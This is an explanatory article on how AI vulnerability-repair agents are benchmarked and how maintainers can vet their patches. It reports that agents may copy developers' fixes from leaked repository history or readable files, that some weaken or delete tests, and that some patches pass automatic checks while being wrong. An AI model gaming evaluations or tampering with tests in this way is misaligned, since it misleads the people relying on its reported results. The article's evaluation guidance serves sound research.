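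According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench leaves each repository's full history in place. If the agents in Shen and colleagues' SEC-bench experiment could read that history, some of the patches that closely matched the developers' may have been copied from it. Copying would also help explain why agents matched the developers' patches more often than models without a repository did.

Evaluators can also give the answer away by mistake. In an early version of Le and colleagues' harness, the agent could read every file in the container, and its instructions sent it to a directory that held the developers' patch and test alongside build scripts and other details of the task. On a PHP bug, the agent listed the files there, and its edits were identical to the developers'. The evaluator should keep the patch and test in a separate place that the agent's user account can't open, and copy across only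 what the agent is supposed to have. But if permissions are so tight that the agent can't install the software a project needs, it may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Good patches that fail

Other faults lower the score. Some of Le and colleagues' runs took tens of minutes longer than their commands could explain, and the agent's log showed nothing unusual. The researchers found the cause by comparing the running times with a record of all traffic to the models. Claude Code was sending every shell command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. The researchers' system didn't pass those requests on, so each one hung for about 120 seconds before Claude Code timed out and ran the command.

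Fifteen such delays would use up their usual limit of 30 minutes per task. The delays affect large projects most, because an agent needs to run more commands there, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the model is bad at large projects. Le and colleagues solved the problem by redirecting the safety checks to a model that their system could reach. They recommend discarding affected runs instead of counting them as failures.

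A refusal can also be scored as a failed repair. *CWE-bench* counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for instance because a safety filter mistakes the task for an attack. This is reasonable for a user who needs a patch, since a refusal leaves the flaw unfixed, but researchers can't learn from a refusal how well the model repairs code.

The most frequent error came from tests. In the web framework Fiber, for example, the agent fixed the cause of a flaw with a patch that did the same thing as the developers'. It then extended an existing test to cover the flaw, as instructed. The developers had changed the same test in their fix commit. When the evaluation software tried to insert their version, it couldn't find the lines it expected, so it abandoned the whole step and recorded a failure.

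Such collisions affected up to about 36 of the 112 cases (32%) in one full run. Not all of these patches were good, so the number of wrongly failed repairs was probably lower. The permission problem affected about 5% of cases, which is still enough to reverse the order of two agents with close scores.

To avoid collisions, the evaluator should restore the affected test files to their original state before adding the developers' changes. This also prevents the opposite error, in which a patch passes because the agent weakened or deleted a test in one of those files. If the evaluator still can't add the new test, it should report an evaluation error rather than a failed patch.

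### How much the agent knows

Even when an evaluation has no leaks or software faults, its designers must decide what to tell the agent. Le and colleagues measured the effect of two such choices, using Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the open-source harness OpenCode.

They first ran all 112 bugs with and without the scripts for building the program and running its tests.

| Language | Bugs | PoC stopped, without scripts | PoC stopped, with scripts | Developer's test passed, without scripts | Developer's test passed, with scripts |
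|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

The scripts mattered most in C and C++, probably because each project has its own way of building and testing. Go and Rust have standard commands that a model can use without the scripts. An agent has to build the program to test its patch, so two evaluations of the same agent on the same C programs could produce quite different scores if only one provided the scripts.

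However, the 20-point rise is only five bugs, and each condition ran once. Even in the most favourable case, where five bugs went from failure to success and none went the other way, chance would produce a result that one-sided about one time in 16 if the scripts made no difference. Results can also vary widely between runs. When Lee and colleagues ran one agent five times on 80 SEC-bench tasks, it solved 30.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points.

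The other choice was whether to show the agent the PoC. Showing it raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 69.4% to 95.2% in Go, where the PoC was readable, but left the share at 92.0% in C and C++. Each condition again ran only once, but a net gain of 16 Go bugs is too large to be explained by chance. Le and colleagues conclude that a readable PoC helps because it shows which function is at fault and how a program is supposed to use it, while a binary file shows only that some input causes a crash.

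That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. Le and colleagues describe the 25 C and C++ PoCs as binary, yet their inventory lists ten binary files, ten text files and five small programs. The agent had also stopped the crash in 23 of these 25 cases without seeing the PoC, so there was little room for improvement. A better test would give an agent the same bugs with the PoC in both binary and text form.

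### A checklist for evaluators

Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Five are used with language-model agents, five were made for older repair tools, and three are collections of vulnerability data that provide no way to run the code. None of the five agent benchmarks addressed every problem they had identified. None of the 13 blocked the agent's network access at the container level, and none documented or controlled the form of the PoC. Six left the full version history in place. *CWE-bench*, which came out after the survey, restricts network access.

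The survey led to a set of guidelines and a short list of what to report. For running an evaluation, the main points are:

- Give the agent a single-commit repository, without the project's history or files left over from earlier builds.
- Block all network access except the connection to the model.
- Keep the reference patch, the developer's test and any notes about the fix where the agent can't read them.
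- Run the reference patch through the whole procedure first. If it fails, the task or the software is faulty.
- Record all requests to models, including any that the harness makes on its own, and discard runs in which they hang.
- Restore altered test files before adding the developer's test.

The published report should then include:

- the exact prompt, with any instructions specific to a task
- the agent's tools and network access
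- where the source code came from and what the evaluators removed from it
- which checks a patch had to pass, with separate results for the PoC and the developer's test
- results with and without any PoC or build scripts that the agent received
- the reason for each failure, such as a broken build, a failed test, a time limit or an error in the evaluation itself.

The list does not cover fixes that the model may remember from training. Evaluators who use public flaws could add the date of each fix and the model's training cutoff, so that readers can compare results on flaws fixed before and after the cutoff.

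## Reading the scores

In November 2026, the best agents could find and repair about two-thirds of the flaws in a broad test on the first attempt, with no hint of what was wrong. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), a survey from the same month, concludes that agents have found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software with no human involved. How often they succeed is harder to determine, because it depends on the flaws, the number of attempts and how the patches are checked.

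### CWE-bench's results

In CWE-bench, the broad test, eleven agents each made four independent attempts at all 250 tasks. Its pass@1 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and its pass@4 is the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of its four attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
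| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | 47.3% | 64.4% | $0.43 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 45.6% | 60.4% | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 45.4% | 64.8% | $2.06 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

All eleven agents failed on 20 of the 250 tasks. The top four agents are within three points of each other on pass@1, and their order depends on the set of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads on the 100 public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie on the 150 private ones.

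Agents did worst on flaws in authentication and in how a program decides which requests to trust, where the best scores were 59.8% and 58.3%. The best score for cryptography and secrets was 79.5%. Different agents lead in different classes of weakness, and *CWE-bench* concludes that no single agent is best throughout. That may well be true, but each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, and four agents with nearly equal scores would change rank from class to class by chance.

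### What four attempts are worth

If every task were equally hard, an agent that succeeded on 67.1% of attempts would succeed at least once in four on

1 − (1 − 0.671)⁴ = 98.8%

of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 managed only 79.2%, because its failures kept falling on the same tasks. It succeeded on all four attempts at 132 tasks, failed on all four at 52, and had mixed results on 66. Retrying could help only with those 66. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with 138 tasks where every attempt succeeded and only 44 with mixed results, so it gained less from retrying.

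The extra successes from making four attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. The benchmark's operators can, because they have exploits and tests for each task. A maintainer auditing code for unknown flaws has neither, and ends up with four patches to choose from. Picking one at random succeeds 67.1% of the time, the same rate as making one attempt, but it costs four times as much. On the 66 mixed tasks, only about 54% of Opus's attempts were correct.

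Retrying until a patch passes a weak check doesn't ensure that the patch is correct. Suppose that for some flaw, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct patch, a 50% chance of producing a wrong patch that stops the PoC, and a 20% chance of failing outright. An agent that retries until the PoC no longer works will almost always return a patch, but that patch will be wrong five times out of eight.

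### Cost and spending limits

Claude Opus 5.5 costs roughly 50 times as much per attempt as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and scores 9.5 points higher on pass@1. Four DeepSeek attempts cost about $0.16 and include a working repair for 73.6% of tasks, a higher share than one Opus attempt repairs for $1.85. The extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the working repair. The prices also exclude the time engineers spend reading patches. Fifteen minutes of that time costs more than any attempt in the table, so a cheap agent that produces more wrong patches can easily cost more overall.

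Another way to spend more is to let a single attempt run longer, but this gained little on PatchBench. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 44.1% to 46.4%. At the $5 limit, Codex used its whole budget on just 6.6% of tasks, so most of its failures weren't caused by running out of money.

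### Passing the tests and being right

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of progress on a fixed set of flaws. It reports a new trial on the 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. The team tested ten combinations of four harnesses and five models, using the versions current in February 2026. Each agent received the code, the crashing input and the crash log. It had up to three tries at a patch and received the error output after each failure. The researchers read all 630 patches, and more than one person checked 456 of them.

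The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). The baseline, from Zhang and colleagues, is a 2025 version of Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which repaired 33 (52%).

| | Passed the automatic checks | Correct when people read the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 baseline | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 |
| Best in 2026 | about 56 of 63 | about 45 of 63 |

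The 56 is an estimate based on the team's statement that about 80% of the best combination's passing patches were correct. The old agent already passed the checks on 84% of the flaws, so counting only passing patches would have shown almost no progress. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing patches that passed but were wrong with correct ones.

The baseline had an advantage, although Team Atlanta describe the two evaluations as having the same setting. Zhang and colleagues ran the old agent three times on each flaw and pooled the results, while each new combination ran once. The true improvement is therefore probably larger than 12 flaws.

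Across all ten combinations, 145 patches passed every automatic check but failed the review. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, which 55 of them did, while 38 fixed a symptom without fixing the underlying cause. For a variant of a well-known flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols, when the right fix was to turn it off. Reviewers disagreed about four of the 145 patches, so the count is slightly uncertain.

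The team also tested whether a model could choose among patches that had passed. The selector, GitHub's Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex, saw candidates from 3 to 10 agents side by side, with no further tests. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, it did better than any individual agent at most candidate counts and tied with the best one at seven and eight. Having more than three candidates didn't reliably help. So a user without the hidden tests can get some of the benefit of several attempts. But these candidates came from different agents, and four attempts by the same agent may all share one mistake, which would leave the selector little to compare.

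### Ten out of twenty

Giovanni Gatti's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes CVE-Bench, a much smaller test with 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects. Five models attempted each CVE with three different descriptions: the full security advisory, a report that described what an attacker could do but not where the flaw was, and the file and function with only a hint of the problem. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the Laguna models are from Poolside.

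| Model | Full advisory | Attack report | Location and hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| laguna-xs.2 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| laguna-m.1 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 19 of 60 (32%) |

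With the full advisory, gpt-5.4-mini repaired 10 of the 20 flaws. A different 20 flaws would probably have given a different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.11.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For an agent that fixes 10 out of 20 flaws, the interval runs from about 30% to 70%, with a standard adjustment for small samples. An agent that fixes a third of such flaws and one that fixes two-thirds could both plausibly get this score.

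With CWE-bench's 250 tasks, the confidence interval extends about five points either way, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.1% means roughly 62% to 72%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many tasks. The interval also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of real flaws, which isn't true of any benchmark, so it doesn't cover errors from leaving out certain kinds of flaw.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more sensitive, because one can ignore the tasks on which both succeeded or both failed. In Gatti's test, gpt-5.5 succeeded where laguna-m.1 failed in 16 runs, and the reverse happened in 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. On CWE-bench, the same calculation supports one difference among the leaders. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that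 Opus never solved. A split at least that uneven would also occur about 3% of the time between equally good agents, so Opus's lead on pass@4 is probably real, though its lead on pass@1 may not be.

Gatti reports four comparisons between OpenAI and Poolside models as significant, with *p*-values from 0.015 to 0.040. These values match a one-sided test, which counts only splits in the observed direction. The more usual two-sided test doubles them, and two of the four then exceed 0.05. The evidence is weaker still because the 60 runs include three on each flaw, and runs on the same flaw are not independent.

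Gatti also argues that gpt-5.5 isn't worth 12 times the price of gpt-5.4-mini, since the test found no significant difference between them. But Gatti estimates that detecting a difference between models from the same family would take about 700 tasks, so a test with 20 tasks can't show that the two are equally good. Giving every agent at most 20 turns and no command line may also have hurt gpt-5.5's performance. In one run, gpt-5.5 identified that a program needed limits on the headers it accepted, then used its last turn to add settings that nothing enforced.

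Some of the tests used for scoring were also faulty, a problem that more tasks would not have solved. Many of the developers' fixes came without tests, so Gatti had Claude Sonnet write them and confirmed that each one failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. Five of the 20 tests still rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers'. Correcting them raised the models' solve rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four runs out of 60. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the comparisons with Poolside's models became significant only after the correction.

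### Why the scores don't form one ranking

The name CVE-Bench is confusing because at least three benchmarks share it. *EviRepair* (2026) cites a different CVE-bench, from 2025, that also tests repair, and *CWE-bench* cites a third, on which a high score would mean that an agent is good at exploiting web applications.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The first version of CWE-bench, which Collinear AI (2026) launched in September, covered 54 types of weakness, and the leading agent passed less than half the tasks. The November version covers 185 types, and the top score rose to 67%. Better models may explain some of the rise, but we can't tell how much from the two scores because the tasks changed too.

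The same agent can get very different scores on different tests. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's tasks and 59.2% of PatchBench's. GPT-6 Astra, one of the four leaders on CWE-bench, is 45th of 48 entries in Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), with 41.1%. CyberBench's overall score combines 60 tasks that require a crashing input and 56 that require a patch, and it counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.4% there with ordinary access and 74.6% with access through the Cyber Verification Program, so the ranking partly reflects what each model is permitted to do.

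Two other results from 2026 come from different tests, so both can be right even though they seem to contradict each other. On CRSBench, a benchmark published by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 86.3% of flaws and Codex with GPT-5.4 repaired 87.3%. Patches had to stop several PoCs and pass the projects' functional tests. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a low success rate for two newer models. Mierczuk and colleagues chose six complex, high-impact CVEs and required a patch to close every known route of attack without any wrong change in behaviour. Because the tests differ, the results can't be used to rank the older models above the newer ones.

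### Questions to ask of a headline figure

Imagine the headline "AI agent fixes 79% of software vulnerabilities", based on Claude Opus 5.5's score on CWE-bench. A careful reader would want to know:

- How many attempts did the agent have, and who picked the successful one? It had four, and the benchmark's hidden tests picked. The figure for one attempt is 67%.
- What did a patch have to pass? It had to block a set of exploits and pass functional tests. No person read every patch that scored.
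- What did the agent know at the start? It had the code and a threat model. A score for agents that start with a crash report would answer an easier question.
- Where did the flaws come from? Researchers planted them in open-source projects, so the score may not carry over to accidental ones.
- How many tasks were there? There were 250, enough to place the score within about five points but not to separate the leaders on a single attempt.
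- What happened to refusals and time-outs? A refusal counted as a failure, while an attempt that ran out of time got credit if the code was already fixed.
- Which versions were involved? The model ran in Claude Code on the November tasks, and another harness or the September tasks could give a different result.

A more accurate headline would be "Claude Opus 5.5 repairs planted flaws in 67% of attempts across 250 test tasks".

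## Accepting an agent's patch in a live project

Suppose the flaw in the weather program is new, and an agent has sent the maintainer a patch for it. Nobody has yet written a reference patch to compare outputs with, or a developer's test. The maintainer has the vulnerable program, the PoC, the old regression tests and their knowledge of what the program should do.

### Checking without a reference patch

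A reasonable procedure makes use of all four:

1. Reproduce the flaw. Build the vulnerable version with a sanitizer and run the PoC.
2. Make the agent state the cause. For the weather program, one sentence is enough: `read_length` accepts lengths above 32, which the file format forbids. A patch that only changes `copy_name` clearly doesn't match that sentence.
3. Search for variants of the PoC, including files that reach the flaw through another part of the program.
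4. Look for sibling code with the same mistake, such as another function that reads a length from a file without checking it.
5. Run benign inputs through the program before and after the patch and compare the outputs. A name of exactly 32 bytes must still load.
6. Run the regression tests.
7. Add a new test that fails on the old code, passes on the patched code and states the correct result.
8. Read the patch.

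*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable checklist for the last step, review. Its reviewers looked for unintended changes in behaviour, weakened security checks, edits to the build system, deleted or bypassed tests, and new security risks. For one model, GPT-5.6-luna, they rejected 26 patches that had passed every automatic check and accepted 66.

An agent can do much of the other work, including writing the new test. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) reports that an agent that writes a fix and a test together produced tests for at least as many bugs as an agent that only writes tests, without producing fewer plausible fixes. But the test can then contain the same mistake as the patch. For example, an agent that wrongly made PHP's `range(9.9, '0')` stop with an error could easily add a test that expects the error. The maintainer should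 therefore read the test's expected result first, because it is usually shorter than the patch and shows the behavior the agent treated as correct.

A correct fix has to change what the program does on some inputs. *The bug fix paradox*, from the team behind the Amazon coding tool Kiro, divides inputs by a "bug condition". The program's behaviour should change on inputs that meet the condition and stay the same on all others. Comparing outputs before and after the patch can only check the inputs where behaviour should stay the same. For example, the old PHP crashed on `range(9.9, '0')`, so it gave no output to compare with the correct answer, a list of ten numbers.

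Someone also has to decide which inputs meet the condition. In a build of the weather program without a sanitizer, a 33-byte name overruns its block by one byte, but the file may appear to load normally. The fixed program rejects the file. A simple comparison would report this as a regression, although the fix is meant to reject that file.

Old regression tests can be wrong in the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRAFIX*, found ten cases where an agent's patch matched the developers' fix in substance but failed because a test required the old behaviour, such as silently accepting a malformed input. A maintainer can deliberately change such a test, but should not let the agent change it unnoticed.

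### Collecting evidence during the repair

Asking for the cause helps only if the agent gets it right. Liu and colleagues' system, ContraFix, works out the cause by comparing runs that crash with runs that don't. One agent alters the PoC until it has both kinds of input. A second adds code that records the values of variables near the crash, runs both sets of inputs, and looks for values that consistently differ between them. It then writes where the mistake is and what rule the program must follow. A third agent uses this to write a patch. The patched program must build and must not crash on the PoC or any of the variants that crashed before.

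In CVE-2018-12248, another flaw in mruby, any of the four variables in use at the crash site might have been responsible. A call with 62 arguments ran safely and one with 63 crashed, and the two runs differed only in the argument count. ContraFix's diagnosis was that mruby had to enlarge its stack before reading the arguments. All the systems that Liu and colleagues compared with ContraFix changed the wrong file.

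With GPT-5-mini, ContraFix solved 168 of SEC-bench's original 200 tasks (84.0%). The patch-writing agent alone solved 48%. Adding a comparison of crashing and safe runs raised this to 75%, and adding a library of earlier successful repairs raised it to 84%. In 20 of the 22 failures that Liu and colleagues blamed on misdiagnosis, the system hadn't produced a good pair of crashing and safe inputs.

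These are large gains, but SEC-bench only reruns the PoC, so they don't show how many of the patches fixed the cause. ContraFix also solved 166 of 225 tasks (73.8%) on PatchEval, which is better evidence because PatchEval runs regression tests as well.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to an incomplete patch. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could make it write files outside the chosen folder. In 2016 its developers found the right cause and added a check, in the right place, that each file's path began with the folder's path. But the check compared characters rather than whole folder names, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. The developers corrected this more than nine years later.

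P2Patch looks for such gaps by having one agent demonstrate the reported flaw, a second repair it, and the first then try to bypass the repair. Later patches must block every successful bypass, and the process runs for up to four rounds. Separate software runs each attempt and classifies it as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Time-outs and failed builds count as inconclusive, so a patch that breaks the test isn't counted as blocking the attack. The software also undoes any changes the first agent makes to weaken the program or the second makes to the recorded PoCs.

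Iranmanesh and colleagues tested this on 101 CVEs in Java, C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked the first PoC. Some of these bypasses may have been close copies of the first PoC, because the software checked only that they worked and weren't exact repeats. With three other models, 31% to 47% of runs had a bypass, depending on the model.

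The researchers then tried the final patches on PoCs that people had written and the agents had never seen:

| | Single repair | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average share blocked, where the official fix blocks them (101 CVEs) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Average share blocked, where the official fix doesn't (40 CVEs) | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| CVEs where the patch blocked everything the official fix blocks | 65 | 76 |
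| Average cost per CVE | $0.45 | $2.09 |

P2Patch is an improvement, but 22 of its 98 accepted patches still left open at least one route that the developers' fix had closed. A failed search for a bypass is therefore evidence that a patch works, but not proof. A PoC can even lead the agent to make a narrower fix. For CVE-2018-17297, the agent fixed one path when given P2Patch's first PoC, but fixed more paths without a PoC.

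Many web applications lack usable regression tests. Wang and Meng, in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, built SlicePatch for PHP applications like these. It replays the proof-of-concept exploit, records which code runs, and gives the model only the parts related to the flaw. For the medical records system OpenEMR, this reduced the code given to the model from about 1.84 million lines to 1,486.

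SlicePatch then runs the old and patched applications side by side and sends both the same varied requests. A patch fails if it causes a PHP error, if an attack still works, or if the two applications respond differently to a benign request. SlicePatch ignores differences in timestamps and other content that changes by itself.

SlicePatch repaired 91 of 96 flaws in 12 applications with GPT-5, and the same number with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and Meng reviewed the successful patches by hand. Without the side-by-side fuzzing, SlicePatch repaired only 80 with GPT-5.

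Across seven models, 35.7% of the 7,002 failed patches had blocked the original PoC. Wang and Meng conclude that more than a third of seemingly correct patches would have been wrongly accepted without further testing, but the 35.7% is a share of the failed patches, not of the seemingly correct ones. About a third of the patches that fuzzing caught had syntax errors, which PHP can detect without fuzzing. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, wrote 94% of those that broke normal behaviour.

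The method also rejected correct patches for two flaws because test requests had changed the database or permissions in one copy of the application but not the other. Restoring both copies to the same state before each comparison would avoid this but slow the testing. In another case, a syntax error broke the login page of the photo gallery Piwigo. The fuzzer spent its whole hour trying to log in, so no attack succeeded and SlicePatch accepted the patch. Wang and Meng have since made repeated login failures count against a patch.

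### Systems in use

Some evidence suggests that agents patch new flaws about as well as old ones. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports plausible patches for 61% to 72% of old flaws and comparable results on flaws that were still open. Several of those patches are now in widely used projects.

In July 2026 Google built this into OSS-Fuzz itself by connecting the service to CodeMender, a patching agent from Google DeepMind. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests. According to SecurityBrief, CodeMender has also used a judging tool to check whether revised code still behaves the same.

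In PVBench, many wrong patches compiled, stopped the crash and passed the old tests, so human review matters. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced CodeMender, its researchers were reviewing every patch before sending it to a project. Google engineers still review the OSS-Fuzz patches, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the beta phase. If Google stops, the maintainer may be the first person to read a patch. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those whose rules restrict AI-written code.

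Google's Chrome team uses agents on its own code. According to AppSec Santa (2026), one agent proposes patches, a second picks one of them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. The team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, but didn't publish how many fixes it had to reverse or how many broke something else.

OpenAI's Codex Security scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. For open-source projects, OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before a maintainer sees it. The engineers also develop and submit the patches, which are therefore the joint work of people and agents. The maintainers decide which patches to merge.

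Anthropic also treats customers and open-source projects differently. Its Claude Security product proposes fixes to companies for their own code, and each company decides whether to use them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws. Before reporting an open-source flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduces it, reassesses its severity and checks for an existing fix (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The maintainers then have to produce the patch.

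The companies have published some totals. The CodeMender total below comes second-hand from Briefly's *Google DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an AI Agent for Automated Code Repair*, and the Codex Security total comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI open sources Codex Security CLI to help developers find and fix*.

| System | Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, six months to October 2025 | 72 | Fixes contributed to open-source projects |
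| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | None at launch | |
| Codex Security, to April 2026 | Over 3,000 | Critical flaws that it helped to fix |
| Patch the Planet, after June 2026 | 679 written, 472 merged | Patches by engineers working with agents |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | Over 2,100 | Flaws patched using Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Project Glasswing, to May 2026 | 75 of 530 | Serious open-source flaws reported and since patched |

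None of these totals shows how many patches were correct. Patch the Planet comes closest to an acceptance rate, with 472 of 679 written patches merged (70%). But Trail of Bits counts the other 207 as still open and has no category for patches that maintainers turned down, so the real acceptance rate could be lower, or it could rise as maintainers deal with the open ones. Another 1,376 reports were still waiting for a patch.

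The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the Glasswing figure for a different reason. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic gives three explanations for the low number: many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers are overloaded. It withholds details to protect users who don't have a fix yet. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't check the figures. The figure of 75 out of 530 measures how fast maintainers fix flaws rather than how well an agent writes patches.

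### The 1Password study

How often a maintainer should expect a bad patch depends on the flaw. The study by Mierczuk and colleagues, which found such low success rates on six complex flaws, came from 1Password, which sells password managers and other security products. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the researchers chose recently disclosed flaws whose fixes needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. The flaws included some in the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim.

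For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts, some with wrong information about the cause or the right kind of fix. They combined these with three working environments and generated 20 patches for each combination. With two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that made

6 × 9 × 3 × 20 × 2 = 6,480 patches.

They excluded 400 where the model appeared to have looked for the published fix. Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing harm. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

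When the prompt contained only verified information, 31% of patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. Checking a bug report before giving it to an agent is therefore worthwhile, but even with verified information, more than two-thirds of the patches were unacceptable.

More than a third of the patches that removed a flaw were also fragile, meaning that a small change elsewhere might expose the flaw again. For example, a flaw in Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications, let user input reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input and left the unsafe component in place. A better repair replaces the component with a restricted one.

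The 26% isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate for security patches in general. The researchers tested only six flaws, deliberately chose hard ones, and got widely varying results among them. 1Password also acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default tool settings may have limited the agents' performance.

As a security company, 1Password may also benefit from publicity about bad AI patches. But it had predicted a success rate above 67%, so it doesn't seem to have set out to show that the models would fail. It has released all 6,480 patches and its software, so others can check its judgements.

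### The maintainer's time

Whether an unsolicited patch saves work depends on how long it takes to review. Suppose a maintainer needs *w* hours to write a fix and *r* hours to review someone else's, and the patch is right with probability *p*. If a wrong patch means starting again, accepting offers of patches takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*w* hours on average. That is less than *w* only if

*r* < *p* × *w*.

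If a fix would take eight hours to write, a patch with a 26% chance of being right saves time only if reviewing it takes less than about two hours. At 71%, the best result in Team Atlanta's trial, the limit is nearly six hours. These limits assume that the reviewer catches every wrong patch, which is optimistic. They also assume that wrong patches are worthless, which is too pessimistic, because a wrong patch may still come with a good PoC or point to the right part of the code.

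Kilian and Ingram write that maintainers have received large volumes of AI-generated patches that have "net-negative value" after accounting for the time spent sorting and reviewing them. The number of findings is also growing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Codex Security produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days of its beta. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports so they had time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average.

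Checking reports before sending them removes some of this burden. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as serious ones. Without those checks, maintainers would have had to work out which reports were false, about one in ten, and which of the others were rated too severely. Some maintainers still prefer to see everything, and at their request Anthropic has sent 1,129 findings without checking them first.

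Maintainers in Patch the Planet are far more positive. One said all the findings were correct and the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side". The same maintainer said other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Another maintainer was glad to have an experienced cryptography reviewer take over sorting reports and preparing patches.

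Trail of Bits published these comments on a page that invites projects to apply, so they are probably among the most favourable. The comments are also about a service in which an engineer spends a full week on each project. They show that maintainers welcome patches an expert has already checked, but provide little evidence about patches that come straight from an agent. Even good reports take time to deal with, and one satisfied maintainer expected it would "take us a while to get through them all".

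A project can shift some of the work to whoever sends the patch by requiring a PoC, a statement of the cause, a new test and the name of a person who has read the code and will answer questions about it. An agent can prepare the first three in minutes, and the named person makes someone outside the project responsible for checking them. The maintainer still has to decide whether the program should reject a 33-byte name or shorten it, because that depends on what the program's users need.

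## How the same tools help an attacker

In repairing the weather program, an agent identifies a suspected flaw and produces a PoC, an explanation of the cause, a set of tests and a patch. An attacker could use most of these.

| Stage | What it produces | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A suspected flaw | Something to investigate and repair | Something to investigate and attack |
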